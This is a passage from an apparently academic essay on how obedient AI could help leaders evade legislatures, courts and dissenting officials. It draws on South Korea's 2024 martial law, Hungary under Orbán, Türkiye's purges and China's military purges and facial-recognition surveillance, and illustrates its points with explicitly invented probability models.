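The vote also depended on party numbers. Opposition parties held 192 of the 300 seats, enough to end martial law without help from Yoon's party. If his party had held 160 seats and stayed united, the Assembly would not have voted against him, and he would hardly have needed soldiers.

Impeachment needed 200 votes. The first attempt failed on 7 December, when most of Yoon's party boycotted the vote. A week later 204 lawmakers voted to impeach him, including at least 12 from his own party. As in Britain, the leader fell because his party was divided, though only eight of its 108 lawmakers needed to defect.

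The courts then needed people to obey them. On 3 January 2025, about 200 of President Yoon's guards and soldiers stopped investigators who had a warrant to arrest him. On 15 January, most of the guards stood aside and the investigators arrested him. Automated gates and security drones controlled only by the president would have kept blocking the investigators unless he ordered otherwise.

South Korea's Constitutional Court examined 16 witnesses, according to USALI's *South Korea's Presidential Impeachment Decision Is Worth Reading*, and unanimously removed President Yoon on 4 April 2025. The presidential office lowered its flag 20 minutes later, according to I-CONnect's *South Korean Constitutional Court Upholds Impeachment of President Yoon*.

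The criminal cases are still going on. In February 2026 a court sentenced Yoon to life in prison for insurrection after finding that he sent the troops to paralyse parliament and arrest leading politicians. Prosecutors called the sentence too lenient (Yonhap, *Special counsel again seeks death penalty for ex-President Yoon over martial law*, 2026). Yoon says he was using a lawful power, and the appeal verdict is due on 26 January 2027 (Hwang, *Two years after martial law*, 2026). In July 2026 the Supreme Court upheld a separate seven-year sentence, partly for using his guards to resist arrest.

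A third case concerns drones that Yoon allegedly sent over Pyongyang in October 2024 to provoke North Korea and create a pretext for martial law. On 4 December 2026 an appeals court reduced his sentence in that case from 30 years to 23, according to Xinhua's *S. Korea's appellate court cuts ex-president Yoon's sentence to 23 years* (2026). The court also sentenced Kim Yong-hyun to 23 years and Yeo to 10. Officers who receive such an order in future will know that men who obeyed this one were sentenced to prison.

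South Korea's current president, Lee Jae Myung, has promised new safeguards, including constitutional reform (Ji 2026, *Two years on, Lee vows to make another insurrection unthinkable*). Stricter conditions for declaring martial law would strengthen the check on authorising it. But Yoon broke the existing conditions, and his plan went wrong only as it was being carried out.

### The legislature's control of money

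Legislatures can also stop an order by refusing to fund it. Charles I of England ruled without Parliament for eleven years, until a war with the Scots left him so short of money that he had to summon it in 1640. This kind of check works only when a leader needs something the state doesn't already have. Yoon declared martial law partly over a budget dispute, just after an Assembly committee had voted to cut his proposals for 2025. But he needed no new money for the attempt itself, since the 2024 budget already paid for the soldiers and helicopters.

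The audits would be different, at least with human auditors. Suppose the tax authority has 1,000 auditors, who each cost $150,000 a year and together can do 5,000 of these audits annually. To finish all 40,000 in one year, it would need 7,000 more auditors and would have to ask the legislature for $1.05 billion. Even a friendly legislature would want to know why. If AI could do each audit for $100, the whole job would cost $4 million, which the authority could probably find in its existing technology budget. These prices are invented, but even at fifty times the price, the AI audits would cost less than a fifth as much as the extra staff.

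Staff also have to be paid every year, so a legislature that changes its mind can refuse to fund next year's salaries, and hiring 7,000 auditors is hard to hide. Once the authority has bought an AI system for ordinary audits, using it against donors may add little to a total cost that covers many other things. The legislature would still approve that total, but would learn much less from it about what the government was doing.

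An automated army would still need expensive machines, which a legislature could refuse to fund. But some legislatures already have little control over money. Riedl and colleagues describe Malawi's parliament as weak partly because the president controls revenue and spending. Brazil's governors have their own budgets, which gives them some independence from the president whatever Congress does. A legislature controlled by the leader's party may also not want to use its power over money. Kukec and colleagues argue that in 2025 the Republican majority in the US Congress failed to defend Congress's constitutional powers over spending and tariffs.

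### The legislature's control of information

Legislators can't stop an order they haven't heard about. They learn what the government is doing from its reports, its auditors, and officials who testify or leak. A week after the declaration of martial law, Kwak told a parliamentary committee about Yoon's phone call. Yoon had also tried to cover up the flawed Cabinet meeting with a false version of the official proclamation, which he later destroyed, but the people who had been at the meeting could still describe what happened.

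If AI had passed on the orders, its logs might have been better evidence than anyone's memory. But a president who destroys a document may also delete a log, and AI would have replaced officials who could decide a week later to tell parliament the truth. AI needn't weaken this check the way it weakens control of money, provided that someone outside the executive keeps a copy of the records.

Someone also has to have the power to demand the records. In the United States, the majority party in each chamber largely controls that chamber's power to demand documents and testimony, so a president whose party holds both chambers has little to fear from either. In Germany, a quarter of the members of the Bundestag can force a parliamentary inquiry. A minority could start investigating the audits even if the governing parties supported the chancellor, though it might still have to go to court for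 particular records.

### Which democracies are most exposed

No one has studied how obedient AI affects democracies with different party systems, so this paragraph draws inferences from the cases above and the earlier calculations. Obedient AI is probably most dangerous in democracies where one disciplined party, personally loyal to its leader, has recently won control of both the executive and the legislature but still depends on officials it didn't choose. The danger is greater where one national system does these officials' work than where coalition partners or state governments run part of it.

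In the earlier calculation, an order had a 36 percent chance of getting past 20 officials, and a 77 percent chance once AI had replaced 15 of them. Suppose that an opposition-controlled legislature would let an illegal order stand 20 percent of the time, and one controlled by the leader's disciplined party 90 percent of the time. If the two obstacles are independent, the order's chance of success is:

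| Who controls the legislature | 20 officials | 5 officials and 15 AI systems | Gain from AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| The opposition | 7% | 15% | 8 points |
| The leader's disciplined party | 32% | 69% | 37 points |

AI roughly doubles the chance in both cases, but the percentage-point increase is much larger where the party has already disabled the legislature, because officials were the main remaining obstacle there.

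Obedient AI would help a party that recently took power more than one that has governed long enough to replace officials with people who would mostly obey anyway. But Poland's governing party still didn't control the whole state after eight years, when it lost the 2023 election. With obedient AI, such a party might need to replace fewer people, and voters would have less time to react before the state worked for the party.

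A president who faces a hostile legislature, as Yoon did, has less to gain from obedient AI on average. But speed matters more in a power grab, and the table doesn't include it. If AI saves the plotters forty minutes, the legislature may never get to vote. Countries where the legislature opposes the president probably face fewer successful abuses of obedient AI, but a higher risk that one of them is a coup.

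This prediction can be tested over the next decade in democracies that automate most of the work of choosing whom to audit or investigate. Politically selective enforcement should become more common there under disciplined single-party governments than under coalitions or divided governments. If it is about equally common under both, party control matters less than argued here. Researchers should compare governments only after a change of power, because a party that controls the legislature can also hide its abuses, and its successors have a strong incentive to open the records.

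The prediction would also be wrong about AI if disciplined parties weakened courts and elections no faster in heavily automated states than in states that still relied on human officials, because AI would then not be adding to the damage the parties cause.

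## Competitive authoritarian regimes

When a disciplined party keeps weakening the checks on its leader, a country can stop being a democracy and still hold elections. Opposition parties still campaign in public and sometimes win, but the incumbent uses the state against them. Levitsky and Way write in *Competitive Authoritarianism* that tax officials in Ukraine, for example, routinely went after businesses that financed the opposition.

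### How incumbents tilt the contest

Levitsky and Way ask whether the incumbent's abuse of the state violates at least one of three conditions for democracy: free elections, broad civil liberties and a reasonably level playing field. Election staff may manipulate voter lists or stuff ballot boxes, though usually within limits. Fraud in Ukraine's 2004 election came to about 10 percent of the vote, enough to change the result but not to make voting pointless. Much of the abuse happens between elections. Taiwan's ruling party used the profits of its business empire to outspend its opponents by more than 50 to 1. In Peru, the intelligence service paid private television stations up to $1.5 million a month to limit their coverage of the opposition.

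Tax offices and prosecutors carry out what Levitsky and Way call "legal repression". In Russia, the oil magnate Mikhail Khodorkovsky started giving money to the opposition in 2003. He soon faced tax charges and went to prison, and the state took his company's assets. Even a technically correct charge is repression if the government overlooks the same offence by its allies. Legal repression also affects people the government never charges, because a businesswoman who sees a donor lose his company will probably keep her own money out of politics.

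### Why some incumbents survive

Levitsky and Way followed 35 regimes that were competitive authoritarian at some point between 1990 and 1995. Their explanation starts with *linkage*, the density of a country's ties to the West through channels such as trade, migration, education and the media. Regimes with high linkage democratised. Elsewhere, the outcome depended on how far the state and the ruling party reached into society and how well they held together. Incumbents with strong organisations stayed in power, while those with weak organisations often fell, especially where Western governments had a lot of *leverage*, meaning the country could not easily withstand their pressure. But the fallen incumbents' successors rarely governed democratically.

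Organisational strength depends largely on obedience. A president about to lose an election needs officials to falsify the count and police to clear the streets afterwards. In Levitsky and Way's account, parties survive such crises best when their members share an ideology or once fought a war together, while parties held together by jobs and favours tend to fall apart. Obedient AI could give a leader some of the same cohesion even if the party lacks a shared ideology or history of war.

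### Captured vetoes and uncaptured officials

In competitive authoritarian regimes, the ruling party usually controls the offices that have the formal power to block the government. Khaitan's *Executive aggrandizement in established democracies* describes elected leaders who disable independent checking institutions or pack them with party members. In Tsebelis's terms, the leader's party has absorbed these offices, so their vetoes no longer constrain it.

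In a competitive authoritarian regime, carrying out the leader's orders still takes many people, and the leader can't pick them all. Obedient AI might therefore matter more there than in a democracy, where parliament or a court may stop the order. It might also matter more than in a closed autocracy, whose ruler has less need to make repression look lawful.

To test this, the table extends the earlier calculation, in which an order needs 20 officials and AI can replace 15 of them. In the last two rows, no formal veto stops the order, and the leader has appointed the five officials AI cannot replace. Each of these five complies with probability 0.99. Each of the other 15 complies with probability 0.95 if the leader has not chosen them, or 0.99 if a purge has replaced the doubters.

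| Regime | 20 officials | AI replaces 15 | Gain from AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Democracy, opposition controls the legislature | 7% | 15% | 8 points |
| Democracy, leader's party controls the legislature | 32% | 69% | 37 points |
| Competitive authoritarian, loyal chiefs and ordinary staff | 44% | 95% | 51 points |
| Competitive authoritarian, after a thorough purge | 82% | 95% | 13 points |

The probabilities are invented, but they show that the argument holds for only part of this regime type. AI helps a leader most when they have captured the top of the state but not the ranks below. After a thorough purge, AI helps less because loyal appointees have already removed most of the resistance. Hungary under Viktor Orbán resembled the third row, and Türkiye is closer to the fourth.

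### Hungary from 2010 to 2026

Orbán's party, Fidesz, won two-thirds of the seats in parliament in 2010, enough to change the constitution alone. It enlarged the Constitutional Court from 11 judges to 15 and filled the new seats. It lowered the retirement age for judges from 70 to 62, which forced out more than 200 of them. It also cut short the term of the Supreme Court's president, András Baka, who had criticised its plans. Péter Polt, a founding member of Fidesz, was prosecutor general from 2010 to 2025. In *Can Péter Magyar Restore Hungary’s Democracy?*, the Princeton legal scholar Scheppele (2026) writes that Polt never prosecuted anyone in Orbán's circle, however visible the corruption. Orbán's allies also took over 80 percent of media outlets. Williamson, Akor and Edgell, in *Democracy in Trouble*, use V-Dem's data to date the breakdown of Hungarian democracy to 2018.

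Elections in Hungary under Orbán remained real but unequal. According to Scheppele's *How Viktor Orbán Loses* (2026), some rural districts had 30,000 voters while some urban ones had 90,000, so a rural vote could count three times as much. Nearly all village mayors were loyal to Fidesz, and some bought votes or threatened to withhold state benefits from people who might desert the party.

Péter Magyar, who challenged Orbán in 2026, had belonged to Fidesz for twenty years and knew how the system worked. He spent most of two years campaigning in the countryside. The security services infiltrated his campaign. The prosecutor tried to charge him with throwing someone's phone into the Danube, but Magyar was a member of the European Parliament, which refused to lift his immunity. When an anonymous leaker hinted at a sex tape, Magyar's supporters made so many AI-generated images of Orbán in bed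 with foreign leaders that nobody could have told a real video from a fake.

Magyar's party, Tisza, won 141 of the 199 seats on 12 April 2026. Sadurski (2026) points out in *Magyar's Constitutional Moment* that Tisza won about 70 percent of the seats with about 54 percent of the vote, nearly the same bonus Fidesz received in 2022. Orbán had built an electoral system that favored whichever party won the countryside, and he couldn't prevent it from favoring Tisza.

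Hungary fits Levitsky and Way's theory only partly, because linkage to the West did not prevent the regime, though it may have helped to end it. Hungary is an EU member, and few countries have closer ties to the West, yet EU subsidies helped to sustain Orbán's government for years. Those ties did protect Magyar from prosecution, and the government's finances suffered when the EU withheld funds from December 2022.

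### A police captain goes public

In July 2025 Hungarian police searched a young man's home and an office on a boat for child pornography. Both targets had worked on Tisza's computer systems. The Hungarian news outlet Direkt36 reports in *Inside the covert operation to bring down the party* that the case began with an anonymous tip to a public hotline, which automatically forwards such tips to the police. An intelligence agency, the Constitution Protection Office, had already phoned police leaders to insist on a search. DW reports that this agency answers directly to the prime minister's office.

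The officers found no child pornography, but they found messages in which someone calling himself Henry tried to recruit the younger man for a plan to take over Tisza's systems and paralyse them before the election. Police leaders, following the intelligence agency's wishes, told the officers to focus on a hidden-camera belt that the two men had planned to use to expose Henry. The men later faced charges of misusing military equipment.

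One of the investigators, Captain Bence Szabó, then described all this on video. According to Daily News Hungary's *Investigator goes public over alleged operation targeting Tisza Party*, he told journalists that several agencies knew about the case but none was trying to identify Henry. Direkt36's *Planting a spy pen might have been part of the covert operation* reports that the authorities searched Szabó's home on the day the first article appeared, less than three weeks before the election, and charged him with abuse of office. The government did not deny the operation but called it a response to Ukrainian espionage.

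Although Orbán controlled the prosecutor, the highest courts and the intelligence agencies, Szabó, a captain in the cybercrime division, could still expose what they were doing. An obedient AI examining the same devices would have looked for child pornography, reported that there was none, and drafted the charge about the belt, and no officer would have needed to read Henry's messages. Szabó may not have affected the result, because Tisza already led the polls, but he might have in a closer race.

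More officials disobeyed after Orbán lost. Scheppele describes memory sticks being leaked from one ministry after another, containing scans of documents that Orbán's people had ordered staff to shred. An obedient AI system managing those records would have deleted them.

### When captured vetoes start to bind

The election also turned Orbán's appointees from absorbed veto players into effective ones. President Tamás Sulyok and the Constitutional Court had never obstructed Fidesz, but they could now block Magyar, and constitutional judges serve for twelve years. Scheppele describes a further trap in the budget process. The three members of a fiscal council were all Orbán appointees, and any two of them could veto the budget. The president could dissolve parliament if it had not passed a budget by 31 March.

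Magyar could escape these constraints because he, like Orbán, had a two-thirds majority. OSW's *Nowelizacja Konstytucji Węgier* (2026) reports that parliament limited prime ministers to eight years in office, counting past terms, which bars Orbán from returning. A later amendment ended Sulyok's presidency in July. Human Rights Watch's *Hungary* (2026) objected that the plan to remove the president and the head of the Constitutional Court lacked due process. In *Magyar's Rule of Law Chainsaw Risks Cutting Down the Roots* (2026), Jaraczewski asks whether Magyar might break the rule of law while restoring it.

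The early evidence is mixed. In August parliament elected a new president, Baka, the judge whose term Orbán had cut short. Tisza nominated him and needed no opposition votes, according to Xinhua's *Andras Baka elected as Hungary's new president* (2026). But in December the Constitutional Court struck down the new government's law on state assets at Baka's request, as Pester Lloyd's *Lex MBH-4iG gescheitert* (2026) reports. The government also plans a 40-member body, including opposition members, to prepare a new constitution, but it will have no power to decide, according to Gábor's *Így készül az új alkotmány* (2026).

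Unlike Orbán's appointees, an obedient AI system in the prime minister's office would have obeyed Magyar from his first day. An incumbent who fears defeat may therefore prefer loyal people with long terms, or may want AI that stays loyal to him after he leaves office. The change of control is convenient for a new government at first, but the next autocrat would inherit the same system, as in Peterson's model. That could happen soon. Scheppele cites a finding that 90 percent of the democracies that recovered from autocratic capture in the last thirty years suffered another autocratic episode within five years.

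### Türkiye after the purge

Türkiye's president, Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, has gone much further in replacing officials. After a failed coup in July 2016, his government dismissed more than 125,000 public employees by emergency decree, as well as about 4,000 judges and prosecutors. It blamed the coup on followers of the preacher Fethullah Gülen.

Software helped choose the targets. Turkish intelligence used data from the servers of ByLock, a messaging app popular with Gülen's followers, to identify about 100,000 people. Courts treated use of the app as nearly conclusive proof of membership in a terrorist organisation. In December 2017 prosecutors admitted that 11,480 people were on the list by mistake, because other apps had connected their phones to ByLock's servers without their knowledge. The navy also used a spreadsheet, the FETÖ-Meter, to score officers on details such as their children's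 schools and their relatives' bank accounts.

Both tools show how a government can turn a political category into a technical one, although neither was AI in the modern sense and people made the arrests. A dismissed teacher had to dispute a server log. In 2023 the European Court of Human Rights ruled for one such teacher, Yüksel Yalçınkaya, and found that Turkish judges had presumed guilt almost automatically from use of the app. Around 8,500 similar cases were pending at the time. A Turkish court convicted Yalçınkaya again the next year.

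Erdoğan has less to gain from replacing the remaining officials with AI because so many doubters are already gone. In March 2025, police arrested his strongest rival, Istanbul mayor Ekrem İmamoğlu, on corruption charges. This did not require AI, since a loyal prosecutor is enough to jail one famous politician. But even a completely loyal tax office would need many more staff to examine the accounts of forty thousand donors, so AI would still help by adding labour.

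### States that may be too weak to automate

Some of these governments may be unable to use AI this way. Levitsky and Way argue in *The New Competitive Authoritarianism* that multiparty competition survives partly because many autocrats lack the coercive and organisational capacity to end it. A tax authority that keeps paper files in a country where most businesses pay no tax, for example, has little data for software to process.

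However, a leader can neglect most of the state and still automate the few offices that deal with opponents, so a state's general weakness is a poor guide to whether it can use AI against them. Orbán's government let hospital air-conditioning systems reach an average age of fifteen years but gave its counter-terrorism police state-of-the-art equipment.

Patronage gives incumbents a stronger reason for restraint. State jobs reward supporters, and in several post-Soviet countries incumbents sent teachers and doctors out to campaign. If Fidesz had replaced Hungary's mayors with software, it would have lost the people who delivered the rural vote. Incumbents are therefore likely to replace auditors and investigators first, since those officials deliver few votes and can cause a lot of trouble.

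### When software chooses the cases

Suppose a country has a million businesses, 40,000 of which gave money to the opposition, and 30 percent of donors and non-donors alike have underpaid some tax. Software reads every return and finds all 300,000 offenders. The tax authority then pursues the 12,000 donors among them, plus 3,000 other businesses to appear impartial. Every charge is true, and the authority tells any donor who complains that the software flagged her and that she did underpay.

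In this example, an offender who gave to the opposition is certain to face a charge, while any other offender has about a 1 percent chance. Proving this disparity requires access to the 285,000 cases that the authority dropped. Human auditors never produced such a list because they could not check everyone. Automated detection gives the leader many more genuine offenders to choose from, but it also creates a record of whom the government spared. If that record survived, it would be excellent evidence for a court or a successor.

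There is no well-documented case of a competitive authoritarian government using AI to pick opponents for tax audits or prosecution. The nearest examples involve surveillance. In 2019 Moscow police used facial recognition to find and arrest a man who had staged a peaceful one-person protest in the metro, though Russia allows far less political competition than Hungary did. In March 2025 Hungary's parliament banned the Budapest Pride march and let police use facial recognition to identify and fine participants. Well over 100,000 people marched anyway, and the police announced that they would not fine them. Software could have identified the marchers, but punishing so many voters within a year of an election would still have been politically damaging.

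The lack of a documented case is weak evidence that none has occurred, because a victim would see only an ordinary, accurate charge. An automatic hotline had passed on the tip behind the raid on Tisza's IT staff, so that raid also looked routine until a policeman explained where the pressure came from.

### Is the United States now in this class?

Levitsky, Way and Ziblatt (2026), in *The Price of American Authoritarianism*, argue that the United States became competitive authoritarian in Trump's second term. Scheppele doesn't use that label, but says Trump has taken over the whole executive branch and turned the state's power against potential opponents. V-Dem recorded the steep American decline described earlier in its latest ratings, which cover 2025, but still classifies the country as an electoral democracy.

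Part of the disagreement is about definitions. Levitsky and Way classify a country as competitive authoritarian if it seriously violates even one of their conditions for democracy, so a country with clean elections can qualify if its playing field is uneven. V-Dem's line between democracy and autocracy depends mainly on whether multiparty elections are free and fair. Ratings can also lag behind events, though their defenders would say this avoids overreaction. In V-Dem's data, Hungary's democracy broke down eight years after Orbán took office.

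The rest of the disagreement is about how badly the opposition is handicapped. Levitsky and Way set a high threshold, calling a playing field uneven only if abuse seriously damages the opposition's ability to organise and compete. In 2025 Trump issued orders against law firms linked to his opponents, and nine firms made deals with him, promising nearly $1 billion in free legal work. That fits the pattern of penalising opposition. But four other firms sued and won, courts have ruled against the administration in many other cases, and state and local officials run American elections. Democrats won the governorships of Virginia and New Jersey in November 2025.

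Opposition victories do not settle the question, since Orbán lost too. Michigan Public's *Orbán's defeat is a win for democracy and a warning to Trump* (2026) reports that political scientists see Trump as following Orbán's methods. Better evidence would be whether donors, lawyers and broadcasters stop helping the opposition because they fear the government. On current evidence, V-Dem's label seems slightly more accurate for the country as a whole, but the federal executive already behaves in ways that fit Levitsky and Way's concept of competitive authoritarianism. For the donors, the label matters less than whether judges and career officials can still stop the audits.

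### A prediction for these regimes

Over the next decade, obedient AI is likely to strengthen incumbents most where they control the courts and prosecutors but still rely on staff they did not choose. After these governments automate the selection of tax and criminal cases, opposition donors will probably make up a growing share of the people charged, mostly with minor offences they actually committed. Fewer insiders like Szabó are likely to come forward. Where the government has already purged its staff, as in Türkiye, the change will probably be smaller and come mainly from the extra labour AI provides.

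The prediction would fail if opponents' share of cases did not rise relative to their share of detected offences after automation, or if it rose just as much in purged states. It would also fail if incumbents in heavily automated regimes lost elections as often as similar incumbents who still relied on people. Strong incumbents may be more likely both to survive and to buy AI, so researchers should compare tax offices that automated at different times within one country. They will probably have to wait until an election like Hungary's brings in a new government that can open the files.

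## Closed autocracies

A closed autocracy has no election that could bring in a new government to open the files. If China's leader wanted to audit forty thousand business owners with ties to a rival in the party leadership, no court would be likely to stop him. The national legislature has never voted down a bill, and in March 2018 it abolished the two-term limit on the presidency by 2,958 votes to two. In a review of research on authoritarian institutions, Egorov and Sonin (2024) write that the Chinese government gradually removed the restrictions on its leader's power.

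The order is still dangerous for the leader because the rival has friends, some of whom may command troops. In *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule* (2012), the political scientist Milan Svolik counted 303 authoritarian leaders who lost power by unconstitutional means between 1946 and 2008. Insiders removed 205 of them, and popular uprisings removed only 32. So even a ruler who faces no formal veto players has to keep insiders from replacing him.

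### What a winning coalition can demand

A ruler's *winning coalition* is the group of people whose support the ruler needs to stay in power. Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and three colleagues built a theory on this idea in *The Logic of Political Survival* (2003). They call everyone who could belong to such a coalition the *selectorate*. A democratic leader needs the support of millions of voters, and can reward that many people only with things everyone shares, such as roads and schools. A dictator who needs a few hundred supporters can pay them privately.

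Suppose a ruler has $1 billion a year and keeps whatever he doesn't pay to his coalition. The coalition needs 500 members, drawn from 1,000 generals, provincial leaders and company heads. A challenger can promise the 500 the whole first year's budget, or $2 million each. But the challenger could later choose any 500 of the 1,000, so a defector has only a 50 percent chance of keeping a place. The ruler only has to pay enough to make staying worth as much as that gamble.

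If supporters value next year's money at 90 percent of this year's, a yearly payment of *g* is worth 10*g* in total, of which 9*g* comes after the first year. The ruler's payment then satisfies

10*g* = *R*/*W* + 9*g* × *W*/*S*

where *R* is the budget, *W* the size of the coalition and *S* the size of the selectorate. This is a simplified version of the book's model, without public goods.

| Coalition | Selectorate | Each member gets | The coalition gets | The ruler keeps |
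|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1,000 | $0.36 million | $182 million | $818 million |
| 100 | 1,000 | $1.1 million | $110 million | $890 million |
| 10 | 1,000 | $10.1 million | $101 million | $899 million |
| 10 | 20 | $18.2 million | $182 million | $818 million |

If AI cuts the coalition from 500 members to 10, and the ruler can still choose members from the same 1,000 people, each remaining member gets about 28 times as much as before. The ruler's total spending on the coalition still falls by almost half, because a member who deserts him is unlikely to get into anyone else's coalition.

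In the last row, only 20 people know how to run the AI systems, and the ruler needs ten of them. Those ten cost him as much as the 500 did, so the coalition's power has moved to the operators without saving him anything. Whether he gains from AI depends on how easily he can replace the people who run his systems, and in late 2026 the people who can build and secure the most capable systems are scarce. That could change if AI became able to do most of their work too.

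### How power-sharing breaks down

A dictator's allies also need some assurance that he will keep paying them, and no court can enforce that bargain. Boix and Svolik (2009), in *The Foundations of Limited Authoritarian Government*, argue that he keeps it only because his allies threaten to replace him. This threat is crude because allies often can't tell whether a ruler who pays them less is cheating or has less to share. Politburos, councils and legislatures help by letting allies meet regularly and learn what the government is doing. Boix and Svolik find that rulers with such institutions last longer and are less vulnerable to economic downturns.

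In this model, the ruler personally controls some share of the power in a country, and any governing coalition needs a certain share. If he controls 30 percent and governing takes 60 percent, he needs allies with another 30 percent. Everyone else, including those allies, controls 70 percent, which is enough to govern without him, so he has to treat his allies well.

If automated policing and administration raised the ruler's share to 45 percent, he still couldn't govern alone, but everyone else would have only 55 percent, too little to replace him. The allies' threat to do so stops being credible once his share passes 40 percent, long before he could govern without them. Boix and Svolik examine only the case in which the elite could govern without the ruler, so this example extends their model. It fits their finding that rulers abandon institutions when power shifts markedly in their favour.

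Allies who could win together may still not dare to try. Under the model's assumptions, an ally rebels only if the challenger's offer exceeds

(share of allies the rebellion needs) × (the ruler's payment + the punishment for failure)

Suppose the ruler has stopped paying his allies, and an ally would accept a loss of $20 million to avoid the punishment. If half the allies must join, the challenger needs to offer only $10 million. If automated security raises the share needed to nine-tenths, the challenger has to offer $18 million, so the ruler can break his promises more safely.

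Svolik adds that rulers tend to take power in small steps, because allies rarely risk their lives over a minor or ambiguous violation. Each purchase of administrative software could be such a step. However, the 45 percent counts as the ruler's only if the people who run the systems would side with him in a crisis.

### Loyalty against competence

Rulers often surround themselves with mediocre people. In *Dictators and their Viziers*, Egorov and Sonin (2011) explain this through a *loyalty-competence trade-off*, in which capable subordinates can better judge which plotters are likely to succeed, and so when to betray the ruler.

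Suppose 30 percent of plots would succeed with the security chief's help. The chief gains 10 by joining a successful plot and loses 20 by joining a failed one. A mediocre chief can't tell the plots apart, so he would lose 11 on average by joining one, and he stays loyal. A brilliant chief can tell which plots would succeed and joins the first one he finds. Weak rulers have the most reason to prefer the mediocre chief. A ruler has to survive a betrayal to punish it, so weak rulers can't rely on punishment to deter the brilliant chief.

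Obedient AI would be both competent and loyal, which would end the trade-off between the two for any job it did alone. But if a mediocre chief reads the system's assessments, he can tell the plots apart too. To prevent this, the ruler would have to read the assessments himself or divide them among several people so that no one else saw all of them.

### Who guards the ruler

The *guardianship dilemma* is that an army strong enough to protect a ruler can also remove him. In *The Guardianship Dilemma*, McMahon and Slantchev (2015) argue that the usual reasoning about this is flawed, because officers who overthrow a government also have to defeat its enemies, so a serious outside threat tends to make them more loyal. They conclude that a ruler has most to fear from a strong army that faces no strong opponent. Soldiers can also bring down a ruler by doing nothing, as in 2011, when the Egyptian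 army declined to fire on the crowds demanding Hosni Mubarak's resignation and he fell.

Automated forces would not plot or stand aside, but somebody has to control them. Suppose five officers do, and each has a 2 percent chance of turning traitor in a given year. If any one of them can command the force alone, there is about a 10 percent chance each year that at least one will try to use it against the ruler. That officer could act without persuading thousands of soldiers to follow him, as a rebellious general must do today.

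The ruler could require all five officers to agree, so that a coup would need all of them, but each could then also block his orders. If each complies with probability 0.95, an order has a 77 percent chance of success, the same as with five officials and 15 AI systems in the earlier calculation. The ruler would therefore still face the guardianship dilemma after automation, when choosing whether to require one officer's agreement or several.

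### Xi Jinping and his generals

Chinese leader Xi Jinping has been removing the people who could threaten him. *Xi replaces anti-corruption leader in purge of China’s army* (The Straits Times, 2026) calls the military purge that began in mid-2023 the country's biggest in half a century. In September 2026 the Communist Party expelled Zhang Youxia, whom observers had long seen as Xi's closest military ally, and Liu Zhenli, the chief of staff. The charges included corruption, forming factions and being "disloyal and dishonest to the party" (The Straits Times, *China expels two top generals from party and military, alleging disloyalty, corruption*, 2026).

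Only Xi and General Zhang Shengmin are still active on the seven-member commission that commands China's armed forces, as Loo reports in *China’s Communist Party pledges tighter discipline ahead of 2027 congress* (2026). Zhang Shengmin led the purges, and the party promoted him to its Politburo at a meeting in October. The meeting also confirmed 33 expulsions, including those of 16 military figures, according to Lianhe Zaobao's *PLA units pledge to root out toxic influences and entrenched problems* (2026). Chen Gang, a researcher in Singapore, told Loo that the party had expelled about a fifth of the Central Committee's full members.

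The charges are weak evidence of what the generals did, because a ruler can accuse a rival of corruption whether or not he is corrupt. But Xi removed the country's most powerful general and survived, without an automated army, which suggests that his allies have largely lost the threat on which power-sharing depends. He also keeps coming to distrust officials who rose after a decade of his own anti-corruption campaign, so a purge evidently doesn't end his doubts about loyalty for long.

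It has also deprived him of competent officers. Zhang Youxia was one of the few leading officers with combat experience. CNA's *What China's new PLA leaders reveal about Xi's unfinished military rebuild* (2026) reports that acting or unconfirmed officers appear to fill many senior posts. A ruler in this position has strong reason to want commanders that are both capable and obedient, which AI seems to offer.

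### AI companies under the Party

The Party has tried to keep the people who build AI from gaining leverage of their own. Jack Ma, the founder of the technology company Alibaba, disappeared from public view for months after criticising regulators in 2020. Since 2023, companies that offer generative AI to the public have had to follow "core socialist values". ChinaFile's *Censorship Is Not Deterring Global Adoption of Chinese AI* (2026) finds that censorship has not stopped Chinese developers from building competitive models.

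The government is now extending its control to exports. In July 2026 officials discussed limits on overseas access to the best models with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai, according to The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026). In October the government proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026) reports that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed a registration process for releasing models openly and licensing them abroad. In a report, the US House Homeland Security Committee (2026) calls the spread of open models a deliberate Chinese strategy, backed by state policy and capital. The committee was arguing for countermeasures, so its account of Chinese motives warrants some caution.

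A public refusal like Anthropic's is hard to imagine under these conditions. The Party can jail a chief executive within a day, but it still needs the companies' engineers, because a good research team may take years to replace.

### Facial recognition and unrest

The best statistical evidence that AI has strengthened a closed autocracy comes from China's use of facial recognition in the 2010s. For *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) collected news reports of 9,267 protests, demands and threats between 2014 and 2020. They also searched almost three million government contracts and found 28,023 in which police and other security agencies bought from facial-recognition companies. One police department in Heilongjiang province ordered a system to cover at least 30 million people.

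Local police bought more AI after unrest. When unrest rose by one standard deviation, purchases in the next quarter rose by about 0.2 standard deviations. Growing cities might have both more protests and more money for AI, so a second estimate used only the unrest that could be traced to local weather, such as thunder and rain. That estimate was higher, between 0.35 and 0.38 standard deviations.

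It was harder to find out whether the AI worked, because police buy it where people protest, so a simple comparison could make AI look like a cause of protest. Beraja and colleagues instead compared how places responded to weather that usually goes with unrest. Such weather had about a quarter less effect on unrest where the police's stock of AI was one standard deviation larger, and about half the effect where they had also bought many high-resolution cameras. AI purchases by hospitals, schools and other non-police bodies made no detectable difference, so the result probably doesn't just reflect richer or better-run cities.

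The police also came to need fewer people. A year after buying AI, forces hired fewer officers, and a larger share of the recruits went to desk jobs instead of patrols. Within two years of a first police contract from a place with recent unrest, the AI companies had produced about 49 percent more software and become three times as likely to start exporting. Spending on repression thus funded better AI, which could then make repression more effective.

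The estimate of a quarter is fairly imprecise, and the researchers do not claim that AI is the main reason for China's stability. They studied public protests, but most dictators face greater danger from insiders.

Later events show the limits of the technology. In November 2022, people in many Chinese cities protested against Covid lockdowns despite the cameras. Police used phone data and facial recognition to find participants, but within weeks the government dropped most of the restrictions. *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (2023), a follow-up paper by the same team, found that autocracies and weak democracies were especially likely to import Chinese facial recognition, above all in years of domestic unrest.

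### Judges, clerks and a system that caught too many

AI may help Xi more than the earlier calculation suggests, because an obedient system would not pretend to carry out an order. In that calculation, which counted refusals, AI raised an order's chance of success only from 82 to 95 percent after a thorough purge. But Chinese officials seldom refuse orders. Anthony Saich of Harvard told Loo that they often "feign compliance" or stay passive, and Xi has complained of "two-faced" officials who praise the centre's directives and then ignore them.

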